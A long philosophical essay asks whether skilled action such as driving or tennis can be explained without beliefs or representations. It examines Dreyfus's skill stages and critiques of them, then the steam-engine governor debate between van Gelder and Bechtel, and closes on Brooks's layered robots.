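# Complex behaviour without propositional reasoning: whether direct response to a situation can explain it

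## The question and the distinctions it needs

People do many complicated things without stopping to think, such as driving home, returning a serve, or keeping up a conversation while cooking. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what explains such behaviour. On one view, people act on what they believe and want, even when no conscious thought comes first. On a rival view, with roots in phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live through it), practice has shaped people to respond directly to the situation, and no beliefs need to come between the situation and the response.

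A driver leaving a motorway in the rain comes to a bend in the exit ramp and eases off the accelerator. One explanation is that the driver wanted to get round the bend without skidding and believed that slowing down would prevent a skid. Another is that years of driving have given the driver a feel for wet bends, and this one looked and felt like a bend to take slowly. In *Intelligence without representation*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002) describes nearly the same case. His expert driver feels that the off-ramp calls for slowing down and knows how to do it "without calculating and comparing alternatives".

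Most people would accept both explanations of the driver's behaviour and see no conflict between them. Whether they do conflict depends on how much each explanation commits us to.

### Beliefs, desires and trained responses

The belief-desire account owes its standing mainly to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when he published his defence of it in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that a person's reasons could not be causes. To illustrate his main argument, suppose that a police car is also parked beside the ramp, and the driver wants to avoid a fine. The driver now has two good reasons to slow down, but may have slowed only because of the police car. Both reasons make slowing down look sensible, so this cannot determine which one the driver acted on. Davidson's answer was that the driver acted on the reason that caused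 the action.

Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Actions* (2004) quotes a later formula from Michael Smith, in which actions are bodily movements caused and rationalized by the agent's desire for some end and belief that moving the body in this way will bring it about. To "rationalize" an action here means to supply the agent's reason for it. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, say that David Velleman named this picture the "Standard Story". They reduce it to two claims: an intentional action requires a mental state that represents the agent's goal, and that state causes the movement.

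Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, mental states whose object can be stated in a that-clause. The driver believes that the ramp is wet and desires that the car stay on the road. *Propositional reasoning* is moving from some of these attitudes to others, or to an action, because of what the that-clauses state. A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something, guides behaviour towards it and can be wrong about it. Its *content* is what must be true for it to be accurate. This definition needs a small adjustment for desires, since a desire for a safe journey is not inaccurate when the journey goes badly. Gehrman and Schwenkler explain the difference with John Searle's idea of direction of fit. A perception is accurate if it matches the world, whereas an intention succeeds if the world comes to match it. Belief is like perception in this respect, and desire is like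 intention.

The trained-response explanation instead uses *dispositions*, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water and this driver tends to slow for shining bends. A disposition cannot be false, though it can be bad to have. Someone disposed to brake hard on ice has a dangerous habit, but the habit itself is not a mistake about anything. This makes dispositions attractive to anyone who wants to explain skill without representation. Dreyfus, following the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, holds that a learner's skills persist as dispositions to respond to what situations call for, not as representations stored in the mind.

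The other half of the explanation is what situations offer. The psychologist James Gibson coined the usual word for this, *affordance*, which means a possibility for action that a situation offers to a creature with given abilities. Starzak and Schlicht (2023), in *Can affordances be reasons?*, use the example of a cup, which affords grasping to a creature with suitable hands. They stress that this is an objective fact even though it depends on the creature as well as the cup. Similarly, the ramp affords a slow, steady turn to someone who can drive, but not to a passenger who can't.

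### Three denials

Someone who says that the driver "just responded" may mean that the driver didn't deliberate, that is, consciously weigh what to do. They may instead mean that no propositional attitude guided the driver's foot, or that no representation of any kind did. The literature often presents these very different claims together. *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise*, a critique, describes Dreyfus's expert as someone whose best performance is not guided by conscious thought, and who responds to the world without the mediation of concepts or propositionally structured representations. Dreyfus himself, at least in 2002, separates the claims more clearly. He concludes that skilled action needs no propositional mental representations, and then adds that it needs no brain representations to which one could assign a meaning.

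Suppose the driver heard on the radio at breakfast that a lorry had spilled diesel on this ramp. Hours later, deep in conversation with a passenger, the driver eases off fifty metres earlier than usual, without weighing options or pausing the conversation. The driver would have slowed at the usual point if there had been no radio report, or if the driver had also heard that a crew had cleaned the road. The diesel is invisible from the car, so the look of the bend cannot explain the difference by itself. The natural explanation is that the driver believed there was diesel on the ramp and slowed early because of that belief.

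Suppose also that an hour at motorway speed has dulled the driver's sense of how fast the car is going, so the driver doesn't slow down quite enough. Some inner state stands for the car's speed and helps to set how hard the foot presses, but it is inaccurate. That state meets the definition of a representation. The driver therefore acted without deliberating, but both a propositional attitude and a representation guided the act.

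I made the story up, so it shows only that the combination is coherent. A defender of the trained-response view could also retell it. Perhaps the radio report altered the driver's readiness, so that the ramp simply looked treacherous when it came into view, and the driver responded to how it looked. But the defender would then have to explain how one sentence heard over breakfast changes how one particular ramp looks without affecting the next one.

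If we take the radio report out of the story, the driver still has a sense of speed. It can still be wrong, but it need not be a belief. The driver may be unable to put it into words or use it in reasoning about anything else, such as when the car will need petrol. In that case, a representation that is not a propositional attitude sets the pressure of the foot. Showing that the driver was not acting on a belief therefore does not show that the driver was not representing anything.

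If beliefs are representations, as is usually assumed, the three claims differ in strength. If no representation guided the driver, then no belief did, and if no belief or other attitude did, then no weighing of attitudes did either, but the converses do not hold. This affects how to interpret the evidence, because people can report most confidently that they were not deliberating during skilled action, and that is the weakest of the three claims. Some philosophers reject the usual assumption and hold that a belief is just a pattern of dispositions. They can say that the driver acted on a belief while denying that any inner representation was involved.

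### The reasons there are and the reasons an agent has

"Reason", like "thought", is an ambiguous word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates three questions about reasons and uses Othello to show that their answers can differ. The first is whether any reason favoured killing Desdemona, and none did, since she was faithful. The second is for what reason Othello killed her, and the answer is her supposed infidelity. The third is what explains his killing her, and the answer is the fact that he believed she was unfaithful.

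A *justifying reason* favours an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which the agent acted. An *explanatory reason* is a fact that explains why the agent acted, whether or not the agent took it into account. Starzak and Schlicht give the example of Albert, who missed the faculty meeting because he forgot about it. His forgetting explains his absence, but it was not a motivating reason, because he did not stay away for a reason.

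A single fact can fill all three roles. The water on the ramp favours slowing down, helps to explain why the driver slowed, and may also have been the driver's own reason for slowing. The two explanations of the driver differ only on whether it filled this last role.

Daniel Dennett gives the best-known illustration of the difference between there being a reason for something and someone having that reason. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, as Starzak and Schlicht report, he compares a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família. There are reasons for the castle's shape and structure, but the termites do not represent or endorse them, whereas Gaudí had his own reasons for building the church as he did. Dennett holds that evolution produced reasons long before any creature could appreciate them, so bacteria, sponges and trees all do things for reasons they do not have.

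Our driver is hard to place on this scale. Practice has shaped the driver's responses roughly as natural selection shaped the termites', by keeping those that worked and eliminating those that didn't, so the response suits the bend whether or not the driver understands why. Unlike the termites, though, the driver can answer when a passenger asks, "Why did you slow down?" It is unclear how much the answer proves. Starzak and Schlicht point to a large body of psychological research suggesting that people often construct such answers afterwards and sincerely mistake them for what made them act.

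The contrast also risks settling the question by definition. If having a reason requires representing or endorsing it, which the termites don't do, then a purely trained response could never be made for the agent's own reason. Some philosophers want a looser condition, and a few ask whether an affordance could itself be an agent's reason.

### The person and the processes inside

"The driver wanted to get round the bend safely" describes a person, while "A signal from the motor cortex relaxed the calf" describes something happening inside a person. The Standard Story tends to blur this distinction because it treats the want as an item inside the driver that moves the leg. Velleman saw that this creates a problem, and *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of it as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

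Hornsby thinks the problem shows that the Standard Story was wrong from the start. Her best argument concerns people who act intentionally by not moving. Someone who does not want to be disturbed lets the telephone ring. That desire explains what the person did, but there is no bodily movement for it to have caused. Similarly, a woman who spoiled a show because she wanted revenge on the producer may have drugged the leading performer's drink or just stayed at home, and the explanation is the same in both cases. Hornsby concludes that such explanations make it understandable that the person did what she did, and that they do not describe one inner item acting on another. I find this persuasive as far as it goes. But people still act because of what they want on this view, and Hornsby does not deny that the explanation is causal. So one can reject the Standard Story and still hold, in contrast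 to Dreyfus, that people act on their beliefs and desires.

The distinction limits what each kind of evidence can prove. A tennis player's report of being wholly absorbed in the game is evidence about the player's experience, but it is almost no evidence about whether the player's brain represents the ball. If a neuroscientist found an estimate of speed in the driver's brain, that would not show that the driver believed the estimate. Dreyfus respects this limit in his 2002 paper, where he argues from experience and then turns to a theory of brain dynamics for separate support.

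### What depends on the answer

If the car behind runs into our driver, it matters a good deal whether the driver slowed because the road was wet or to frighten someone following too closely. The foot movement and the damage may be identical, but we blame people partly for the reasons they act on. If the driver slowed from training, without any reason of their own, the blame would belong elsewhere, perhaps with how they had learned to drive.

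Dreyfus gives part of an answer by contrasting a person whose arm moves because of an electrode in the brain with a tennis player who lets the state of the game draw out the stroke. He argues that the player is still an agent, provided that the player could stop at will and the movement comes from the situation that player and court form together. The ability to stop is a plausible basis for holding people answerable for what they do automatically. But it does not distinguish the careful driver from the spiteful one, since both could have kept a foot on the accelerator.

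The answer also affects which creatures we think can act on their own reasons. Perhaps few animals can if this takes propositional attitudes, but a great many can if learned dispositions are enough. Moral judgement requires even more. As Starzak and Schlicht observe, it makes little sense to say that a lion has a moral reason not to kill cubs, though lions may well deserve moral consideration from us. The argument included machines early on. Gehrman and Schwenkler recount that Dreyfus was arguing in the 1970s and 80s that computers could not be intelligent without bodies.

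### The main positions

Defenders of common-sense psychology hold that beliefs and desires explain action, including fast and practised action, much as people ordinarily think. Intellectualists add that propositional knowledge guides intelligent action and that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Many cognitive scientists are less committed to beliefs but insist that skilled behaviour depends on representations, most of them unconscious and some of them not propositional. John McDowell, Dreyfus's main opponent in the 2000s, holds that conceptual capacities are already at work in perception and action, even when the agent does not stop to reflect.

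On the other side, Dreyfus uses *skilled coping* to mean practised, absorbed action that responds directly to what the situation calls for, and he holds that it needs no representation of a goal. *Enactivism* is the view that cognition consists in a living agent's active dealings with its surroundings. In its original form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, it rejects the idea that the main function of cognition is to represent and compute. *Radical enactivism*, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed, is the thesis that basic cognition has no content. Some roboticists have reached a similar view by building machines that move around with little or no inner model of their surroundings.

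A third group, including Starzak and Schlicht, thinks both sides tie acting for a reason too closely to intellectual endorsement. They think a footballer who dribbles left around a defender can do so for a reason of her own without having considered that reason.

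## Dreyfus's account of expert action

Hubert Dreyfus came to the study of skill through an argument about computers. He recalls in *Two Essays by Hubert Dreyfus* (2008) that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invited him in 1963 to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They held that minds and digital computers both think by drawing inferences from symbols that stand for things in the world. Dreyfus thought they had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme that relied on Descartes's mental representations and Kant's view of concepts as rules. He suspected that the programme would fail for reasons Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had already given.

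Dreyfus argued that people don't get about by following rules, and that the rules teachers give are for beginners. He and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, developed this account in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980). He used the stages again in his 2002 paper. In a 2005 address, which he also published as *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006), he used his account of skill to argue against John McDowell. He complained that philosophers describe the conceptual upper floors of knowledge and ignore the ground floor, where adults cope with the world much as infants and animals do.

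### From rules to responses

The five stages describe how an adult learns a skill from an instructor. Dreyfus grants that children learn many skills by imitation or trial and error, but he thinks instruction makes the change easier to see.

The instructor gives a *novice* features that anyone can recognise without experience, and rules for acting on them. A learner driver shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. A chess beginner learns a fixed value for each piece and exchanges pieces whenever the captures are worth more than the losses. An *advanced beginner* also uses features that nobody can define beforehand. The driver shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and has to learn that sound from examples because words don't capture it. The chess player learns to spot a weakened king's side in the same way. The player still follows a maxim, "attack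 a weakened king's side", but only someone who can recognise such positions can apply it.

The learner comes to notice far too much and cannot tell what is important. *Competent* performers deal with this by choosing a plan that makes some features important and lets them ignore the rest. No teacher can list the right plan for every situation, so they have to choose one without being sure it is right. Success elates them, and failure feels like their own fault. Dreyfus thinks these emotions are essential to further progress, and that someone who avoids the risk by keeping to detached rule-following will stagnate. As long as the learner stays emotionally involved, outcomes strengthen the responses that work and inhibit those that don't. The learner's theory of the skill gradually gives way to an ability to tell situations apart, with a response attached to each.

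A competent driver on an exit ramp considers the speed, the road surface and the time available, decides that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, lift the foot altogether or brake. A proficient driver simply sees that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert sees both that the car is going too fast and what to do. Dreyfus attributes this to finer discrimination. The proficient driver recognises one kind of situation, too fast for the bend, whereas the expert's brain has divided it into smaller kinds that each call for a single action, so the expert has nothing left to decide. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and supposes that drivers can distinguish a similar number of traffic situations.

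On this account, other abilities have replaced the rules, and the expert is not just applying the rules faster or without noticing. A critic could accept Dreyfus's description of every stage and still deny this. As White observes in *Hubert Dreyfus*, the critic could hold that experts still deliberate, with richer representations than before, but are not fully aware of it. According to White, Dreyfus replies that people read unnoticed deliberation into expertise because they already believe that action requires deliberation. That may be true of some of them, but it is not evidence against their belief. Dreyfus has a better reason for thinking that something other than rules must take over.

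### Which features matter

The driver approaching the ramp could take account of the rain, the tyre tread, the time, the song on the radio and the colour of the lorry in front. Most of these are usually irrelevant, but almost any of them could matter. The lorry's colour, for example, matters if it identifies a firm whose lorries shed gravel. Someone could write a rule about gravel lorries, but the driver would then have to recognise when that rule was relevant, and there are countless other such rules.

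This is one form of the *frame problem*, the problem of how a system that stores its knowledge as separate facts can find the few relevant to its present situation without searching through them all. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed to solve it with "frames", stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed a frame for that, it would need another frame to select that one, and so on without end. He concluded that the whole approach was wrong. Wheeler, who calls this analysis seminal, has proposed a solution that combines Heidegger's phenomenology with cognitive science, though Dreyfus did not accept it.

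The argument from relevance is probably Dreyfus's best. If every judgement of relevance required another rule, nobody could begin to act, so at some point people must respond to what matters without consulting a rule. But this doesn't show that beliefs play no part in what they do. A driver who hears on the radio about a diesel spill on a ramp may need no rule to see that the report matters there, and may still slow early because they believe it.

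Merleau-Ponty had used a similar argument about memory. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, said that an object seen from the front seems to have a back because it reminds us of similar objects. Merleau-Ponty replied that things resemble one another in many ways, so we must already have recognised the object before the right memories could come to mind. In his view, past experience changes what we see rather than adding a memory to it.

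Dreyfus called the resulting loop the *intentional arc*. Practice changes how a situation looks to the learner, how it looks prompts a response, and if the response goes badly, the learner comes to distinguish such situations more finely. For Dreyfus, this is how a skill can persist as a disposition. How a thing looks also depends on what the person is doing. In White's example, a kitchen knife looks like something to chop with when there are onions to prepare and like something to put away when we are clearing up.

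In 2002 Dreyfus used feed-forward neural networks as a model of how a brain could do this. Such a network passes activity from its inputs to its outputs through connections of adjustable strength. A trainer presents an input and adjusts the connections until the network produces the right output, after which similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. The network stores no examples to look up, and past examples affect its behaviour only through the strengths of its connections. In more sophisticated networks, the units between input and output are already active when an input arrives, and Dreyfus compared this activity to the expectations that an expert brings to a situation. However, he had earlier written in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* that neural networks still had a long way to go before they could have an intentional arc.

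A network of this kind avoids the regress of frames because it never has to look anything up. But as Dreyfus pointed out, the problem of relevance returns in another form. A network should respond to new inputs of the same type as those it learned from, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. Suppose a network was trained to slow down for wet bends, and every wet bend in its training was also dark. If it then slows for a dry bend at dusk, we could say that it has generalised badly, or equally that it learned to slow for dark bends and is doing so correctly, since its training fits both descriptions.

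People's experience is ambiguous in the same way, yet they mostly generalise alike. Dreyfus attributes this to three things they share. Their similar brains limit how they can respond to an input. Their similar bodies shape what they encounter; for example, they all meet things within arm's reach early and often. They also find similar outcomes satisfying, which leads them to treat situations as alike when the same response brings satisfaction. A network without a body has no arms or needs, and Dreyfus thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a network would fail to generalise as people do.

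This prediction looks weaker now than it did in 2002. Networks without bodies, trained on enormous amounts of human writing and many pictures, often classify things in ways people find natural. Dreyfus could reply that people with bodies produced the writing and pictures, and that the networks learned from these which things humans find similar. But then a system without a body can respond to those similarities, provided it learns from material produced by people who have bodies.

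### Acting without a goal in mind

To learn from success and failure, a learner must be able to tell them apart, which seems to require a representation of the goal. Dreyfus answers with Merleau-Ponty's idea of *maximal grip*, the body's tendency to move towards the best available hold on its situation. In front of a painting, people step back or forward until they can take in both the whole and its details. They don't work out the best distance beforehand, and most could not say what it is. In *Doing Without Representation*, Webber describes passengers in a lift who shuffle to the distance from each other that their culture finds acceptable, without planning to or knowing what that distance is.

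Dreyfus's main example is a tennis stroke. A beginner tries to keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels the arm drawn into position, with a tension that eases as the stroke comes closer to fitting the situation. The expert can't describe the final position in advance and only senses whether the stroke is getting nearer to it. Merleau-Ponty compares this to a soap bubble, which becomes round because each part of the film responds to local forces, although nothing in the bubble represents a sphere.

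Unlike a tennis player, a soap bubble doesn't learn, and Dreyfus admits that the player's success can still look like magic. He compares it to the children's game in which one player searches for an object and another, who knows where it is, calls out "hot" or "cold". The comparison raises the question of what in the brain could give this feedback if nothing in the brain represents the goal.

Dreyfus takes his answer from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how animals such as rabbits learn. On Freeman's theory, learning changes the connections between neurons so that a familiar type of situation gives the brain something like a landscape of hills and valleys, in which height corresponds to energy. Brain activity tends to move down into the nearest valley, or *basin of attraction*. As Dreyfus applies the theory, the animal makes whatever movements bring its brain closer to the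 bottom, and a tennis player presumably feels the slope as tension. The slope gives the direction of improvement at each point, so nothing has to represent where the bottom is.

Dreyfus concedes that one could call such an attractor a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action based on it. He seems to concede too little. On Freeman's theory, learning associates a basin with a particular kind of object, and activity in the basin guides what the animal does. A misleading smell could presumably put a rabbit's brain into the wrong basin, so that the rabbit behaved as if food were there when it wasn't. That comes close to misrepresenting the situation, which only a representation can do.

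But this process need not involve anything like a statement, and the player need not picture the finished stroke. *Representation and deliberate action*, an article on Dreyfus's use of Merleau-Ponty, notes that what a representation is depends on the level at which a theory places it, from conscious images in perception to other levels of cognitive activity. Dreyfus has a good case against conscious images of the goal and some case against propositional attitudes. His case against all unconscious representations is much weaker.

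### What experts can report

Dreyfus also argues from speed and from experience. Excellent chess players can take five to ten seconds a move, or even less, without playing much worse, and he infers that they must then rely almost entirely on intuition. Whether this follows depends on how much thinking a player can do in five seconds.

Dreyfus directs his argument from experience chiefly at his Berkeley colleague John Searle, who held that people who act intentionally experience their own action as causing their body to move. Dreyfus asks us to check this against our own experience. Gehrman and Schwenkler list some of his examples, including rolling over in bed, gesturing in conversation and drumming one's fingers during a dull lecture. These movements are organised and often have a purpose, but hardly anyone notices an experience of causing them. Dreyfus also liked to quote the basketball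 player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later. When experts do notice something, Dreyfus says, they notice the situation drawing the action out of them.

Even if all this is accurate, an expert's action may depend on a process the expert does not feel. Similarly, anyone who hears "The dog that chased the cat was tired" knows at once that the dog was tired, even though "the cat" comes right before "was tired". The listener must have been sensitive to the structure of the sentence, but is not aware of having worked anything out.

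Dreyfus's opponents can't rely on experience. We find an intention whenever we attend to what we are doing, but this doesn't show that the intention was there before we attended. The philosopher Sean Kelly, whom Gehrman and Schwenkler quote, compares this inference to that of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time the child looks.

A further objection is that Dreyfus may not be entitled to appeal to experience as evidence. As Zahavi (2012) points out in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, Dreyfus describes absorbed coping in two incompatible ways. Sometimes he treats it as an experience in which the player feels the situation call for a stroke, and sometimes as involving no experience. To illustrate the second view, he compares the expert to a pilot following a radio beacon that signals only when the plane strays off course, and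 likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. Zahavi asks how anyone can describe what skilled coping is like if it is unconscious.

Dreyfus can't appeal to reflection to show what absorbed coping is like, because he thinks that reflecting on it transforms it. He can't appeal to interviews with experts either, because he regards their reports as rationalisations after the event. He could infer what coping is like from how experts behave, but that would be close to ordinary psychology, and it is hard to see why he should call it phenomenology. Zahavi adds that nobody could know that reflection falsifies an experience without some other access to it for comparison.

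Zahavi holds that absorbed action is not mindless. A tennis player can be aware of playing without watching herself play. There is something it is like for her to make the stroke, and she experiences it as her own before she thinks about it. Dreyfus overlooks this because he equates self-awareness with self-monitoring. Sartre and Heidegger, whom he counts as allies, held that conscious experience always includes some unreflective awareness of oneself.

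Dreyfus could accept most of this and keep the core of his position. The awareness Zahavi describes requires no concepts or language, and Zahavi thinks infants and animals have it too, so its presence in the tennis player doesn't show that she is acting on beliefs. McDowell's claim that her play also draws on conceptual capacities is separate and stronger.

In a note, Zahavi also raises a stronger objection to the 2005 address. Dreyfus wants to show that the coping we share with infants is more basic than conceptual thought, yet many of his examples are chess masters and fighter pilots, who used concepts when they learned their skills. Such cases could show at most that people stop using concepts as they improve, not that they could have acquired the skills without them.

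The philosopher Simon Høffding interviewed the four members of the Danish String Quartet about what absorption is like. In *What is Skilled Coping?* he uses the interviews to argue that Dreyfus draws too sharp a line between coping and reflection. He found a range of connected states, from highly reflective stances to trance-like absorption, where Dreyfus sees a single state. In *From ragdoll to battle commander*, Høffding (2018) distinguishes the quartet's usual ways of performing from rarer "intense" forms of absorption, in which the players' awareness of themselves changed.

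Four musicians are a small sample, and they were recalling their performances afterwards. Dreyfus would probably have dismissed their reports as rationalisations, but he could hardly do so while relying on Larry Bird, who was also recalling his own play. He might reply instead that the quartet's reflective moments were not coping, since he allows that experts monitor themselves in difficult or unfamiliar circumstances. That would be reasonable if such moments were brief interruptions. But if they are an ordinary part of playing a quartet well, he can exclude them only by defining coping as the parts of a performance that involve no reflection, which would make his claim that coping is unreflective trivially true. White suggests a more generous version of Dreyfus's view, in which experts can deliberately practise and extend their skills, and this effort makes later absorption possible.

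### A rival description

Gehrman and Schwenkler think that critics are wrong to ask Dreyfus for proof that beliefs and desires never cause skilled action. He needs only a description of such action that is at least as plausible as the standard one, so that philosophers stop treating the standard one as compulsory. Gehrman and Schwenkler see the same aim in his attack on the computer model of the mind in the 1970s, when he said that the most he could hope for was to make people aware that it was "not the only possible direction".

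They also apply the description to giving a lecture on a familiar topic, to show that it can cover intellectual work. A good lecturer adjusts pace and emphasis, watches the room and steers the discussion, but attends to the class rather than to herself as a lecturer. She would teach worse if she narrated her own teaching as she went along. This account of lecturing is recognisable, but it neither mentions nor rules out a prior intention that causes the words.

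They also try to distinguish expertise from autopilot. On Monday a driver attends to the road, changes gear smoothly and times the lights well. On Tuesday the same driver is absorbed in an argument by voice message, grinds the gears and arrives at the wrong place. They say the difference lies in what the driver is absorbed in. But this is hard to reconcile with Larry Bird, who passed the ball well without realising he had passed it, or with anyone who drives well through a long conversation. In these cases the skill seems to survive although the person's attention is elsewhere.

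Reading Dreyfus in this way protects him from the charge that experience can't prove his view, but it makes that view one option among others, and in 2002 he claimed more. He said that Freeman's work allowed him to defend, at the level of the brain as well as of experience, the claim that the representationalist philosophy of mind is mistaken. To support that claim, he would need to show that a system that represents nothing could produce behaviour so well fitted to its surroundings.

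## How behaviour can be controlled without an inner model: governors, robots and fly balls

The best-known candidate for a system that controls behaviour without an inner model is the governor of a steam engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used it in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995) to show that a machine could do a delicate job without the symbols and calculations that most cognitive scientists expected to find behind intelligent behaviour. Roboticists and people who study ball games have proposed other candidates. All of them are simple enough that we can trace how they work from start to finish, which nobody can yet do with a tennis player.

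A system can contain representations without having a *world model*, an inner structure that can be used to predict the effects of possible actions. A fuel gauge, for example, represents the petrol in the tank, but the gauge alone is not enough to predict how far the car would get on different routes.

### The steam-engine governor

A steam engine that drives looms should run at a steady speed, but it speeds up when the boiler pressure rises and slows down when someone connects another loom. A worker at the steam valve could correct for this, but perhaps not quickly enough, as Weinberger (2025) remarks in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*.

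Van Gelder first imagines how a programmer would automate the worker's job. The machine would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure it needed and then how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the parts this would take, including gauges, components that calculate, and an executive that keeps the steps in order. Each part would pass on symbols that stand for a speed or a pressure.

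James Watt's governor has none of these parts. The engine turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing out and up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve and closes it as they rise. If someone disconnects a loom, the engine speeds up, the arms rise, less steam gets in, and the engine slows down again.

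Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and the left-hand side is the angle's acceleration. The engine's speed is ω and n is the gearing constant, so nω is the spindle's speed. The strength of gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity back towards the spindle, and the last is friction, which opposes any movement of the arms and so allows them to settle.

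Once the arms have settled, the acceleration and the friction term are both zero, so the other two terms must balance, which gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle that turns once a second, the arms settle at about 60 degrees. They rise to about 66 degrees if the spindle turns ten per cent faster and drop to about 52 if it turns ten per cent slower.

This equation takes the engine's speed as given. Weinberger describes how that speed changes with a second equation, I dω/dt = P₁ − P, where P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the workload, and I is the inertia that resists changes in speed. P₁ depends on the valve, and therefore on θ, so each equation contains a quantity that the other governs. Two systems related in this way are *coupled*, meaning that the state of each continuously affects how the other is changing.

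The governor has no counterpart to the programmer's steps. There is never a moment when it has measured the speed but not yet begun to adjust the valve. It also contains no record of the desired speed. Weinberger shows that the governor can't hold the engine's speed constant, though textbooks often say it does. The same arms gauge the speed and move the valve, so they can hold the valve at a new setting only if the engine runs at a new speed. An engine with more looms to drive therefore gets more steam and settles at a slightly lower speed. Dreyfus wanted an example of movement towards a good state without a representation of that state, and the governor is a better example than a soap bubble because it performs a task.

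But coupling gives good control only if someone gets the proportions right. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) showed that if the governing action is too strong, the corrections overshoot and the machine swings more and more violently.

### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

The obvious objection is that the arms represent the engine's speed. Van Gelder expected it, and Wheeler reports two of his replies from an earlier version of the argument. One is that the arm angle both depends on the speed and controls it, so it is not simply an effect that indicates its cause. The other is that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. Just after the load changes, when the governor matters most, the arms are still adjusting. In 1995 van Gelder added that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that the idea of one thing standing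 for another is too simple to describe how the arms and the engine affect each other.

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation". On his account, a representation carries information about one thing for a process that uses it. Here the arm angle carries information about the speed of the flywheel, and the valve uses it. He points out that the three parts work on different principles. Steam pressure and the load determine the flywheel's speed, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. We understand why the device works only when we see that the angle stands in for the speed.

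Bechtel's account explains why biologists call certain cells in a frog's retina bug detectors, even though the cells fire when any small blob moves across their field. The frog responds to the firing in a way that suits catching bugs, and Bechtel thinks this use, rather than the correlation with moving blobs, determines what the cells represent.

Van Gelder's two replies do not seem to refute this. A driver's sense of speed makes the driver brake, which changes the speed, but it is still a sense of speed. A thermometer just carried indoors shows the wrong temperature for a few minutes, and during that time it is representing the temperature inaccurately. Bechtel goes further and accepts Ruth Millikan's view that a device designed to detect radiation leaks represents leaks even if every alarm it gives is false.

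Suppose rust holds the governor's arms too low, so the valve opens too far and the engine runs too fast. We would naturally say that the arms indicate a lower speed than the true one. If so, the arm angle stands for the engine's speed, guides the valve and can be wrong, which is enough to make it a representation. Hutto and Myin would object that carrying information about speed does not amount to having content.

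Van Gelder can concede this and keep much of his case. The arm angle is not a symbol in a calculation. It is also not a model, because nobody could use it to work out what would happen if the valve opened fully with half the looms disconnected. He has shown that a device can regulate something well without a model or step-by-step calculation, but not that it can do so without representing anything.

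He would also need an argument to get from engines to minds. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about the governor and recommends the MONIAC instead, a 1940s machine in which water flowed between tanks as money flows through an economy. Its parts affected one another continuously, much as the governor's do, but economists built it to compute, and its water levels stood for sums of money. So continuous coupling does not by itself exclude computation or representation. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, presents the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis, and the governor can only illustrate what it might mean.

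### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to show that the same approach could produce something more like animal behaviour. Dreyfus later used the title of Brooks's 1991 paper, *Intelligence without representation*, for his own. Most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and only then moved, by which time the room might have changed. Brooks thought it better "to use the world as its own model". He divided the control system into layers, one for each activity, such as avoiding things or exploring, and connected each layer to the sensors and motors.

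One of his robots, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars that measured the distance to nearby objects about once a second. The bottom layer kept it from hitting anything. One module stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with nearer objects pushing harder, then added up the pushes and turned the robot in the resulting direction. With only this layer running, Allen sat still in an empty room and backed away from anyone who approached.

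The layer above made the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a random heading, combined it with the pushes from the sonars, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. A third layer made the robot look for distant places and steer towards them. It replaced the random heading with its own, tracked how far obstacles had diverted the robot, and corrected the heading.

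Brooks called this design the *subsumption architecture*. A higher layer can briefly replace a signal entering a lower module or block a signal leaving it. The lower layer keeps running throughout and needs no information about the layers above it. If the exploring layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering and still avoids obstacles.

Suppose someone steps in front of Allen as it heads for the far end of a corridor. The sonar echoes make the robot turn aside, and once it has passed the person, the exploring layer brings it back on course. No part of the robot contains a plan to go round the person, though a spectator might say that it decided to do so.

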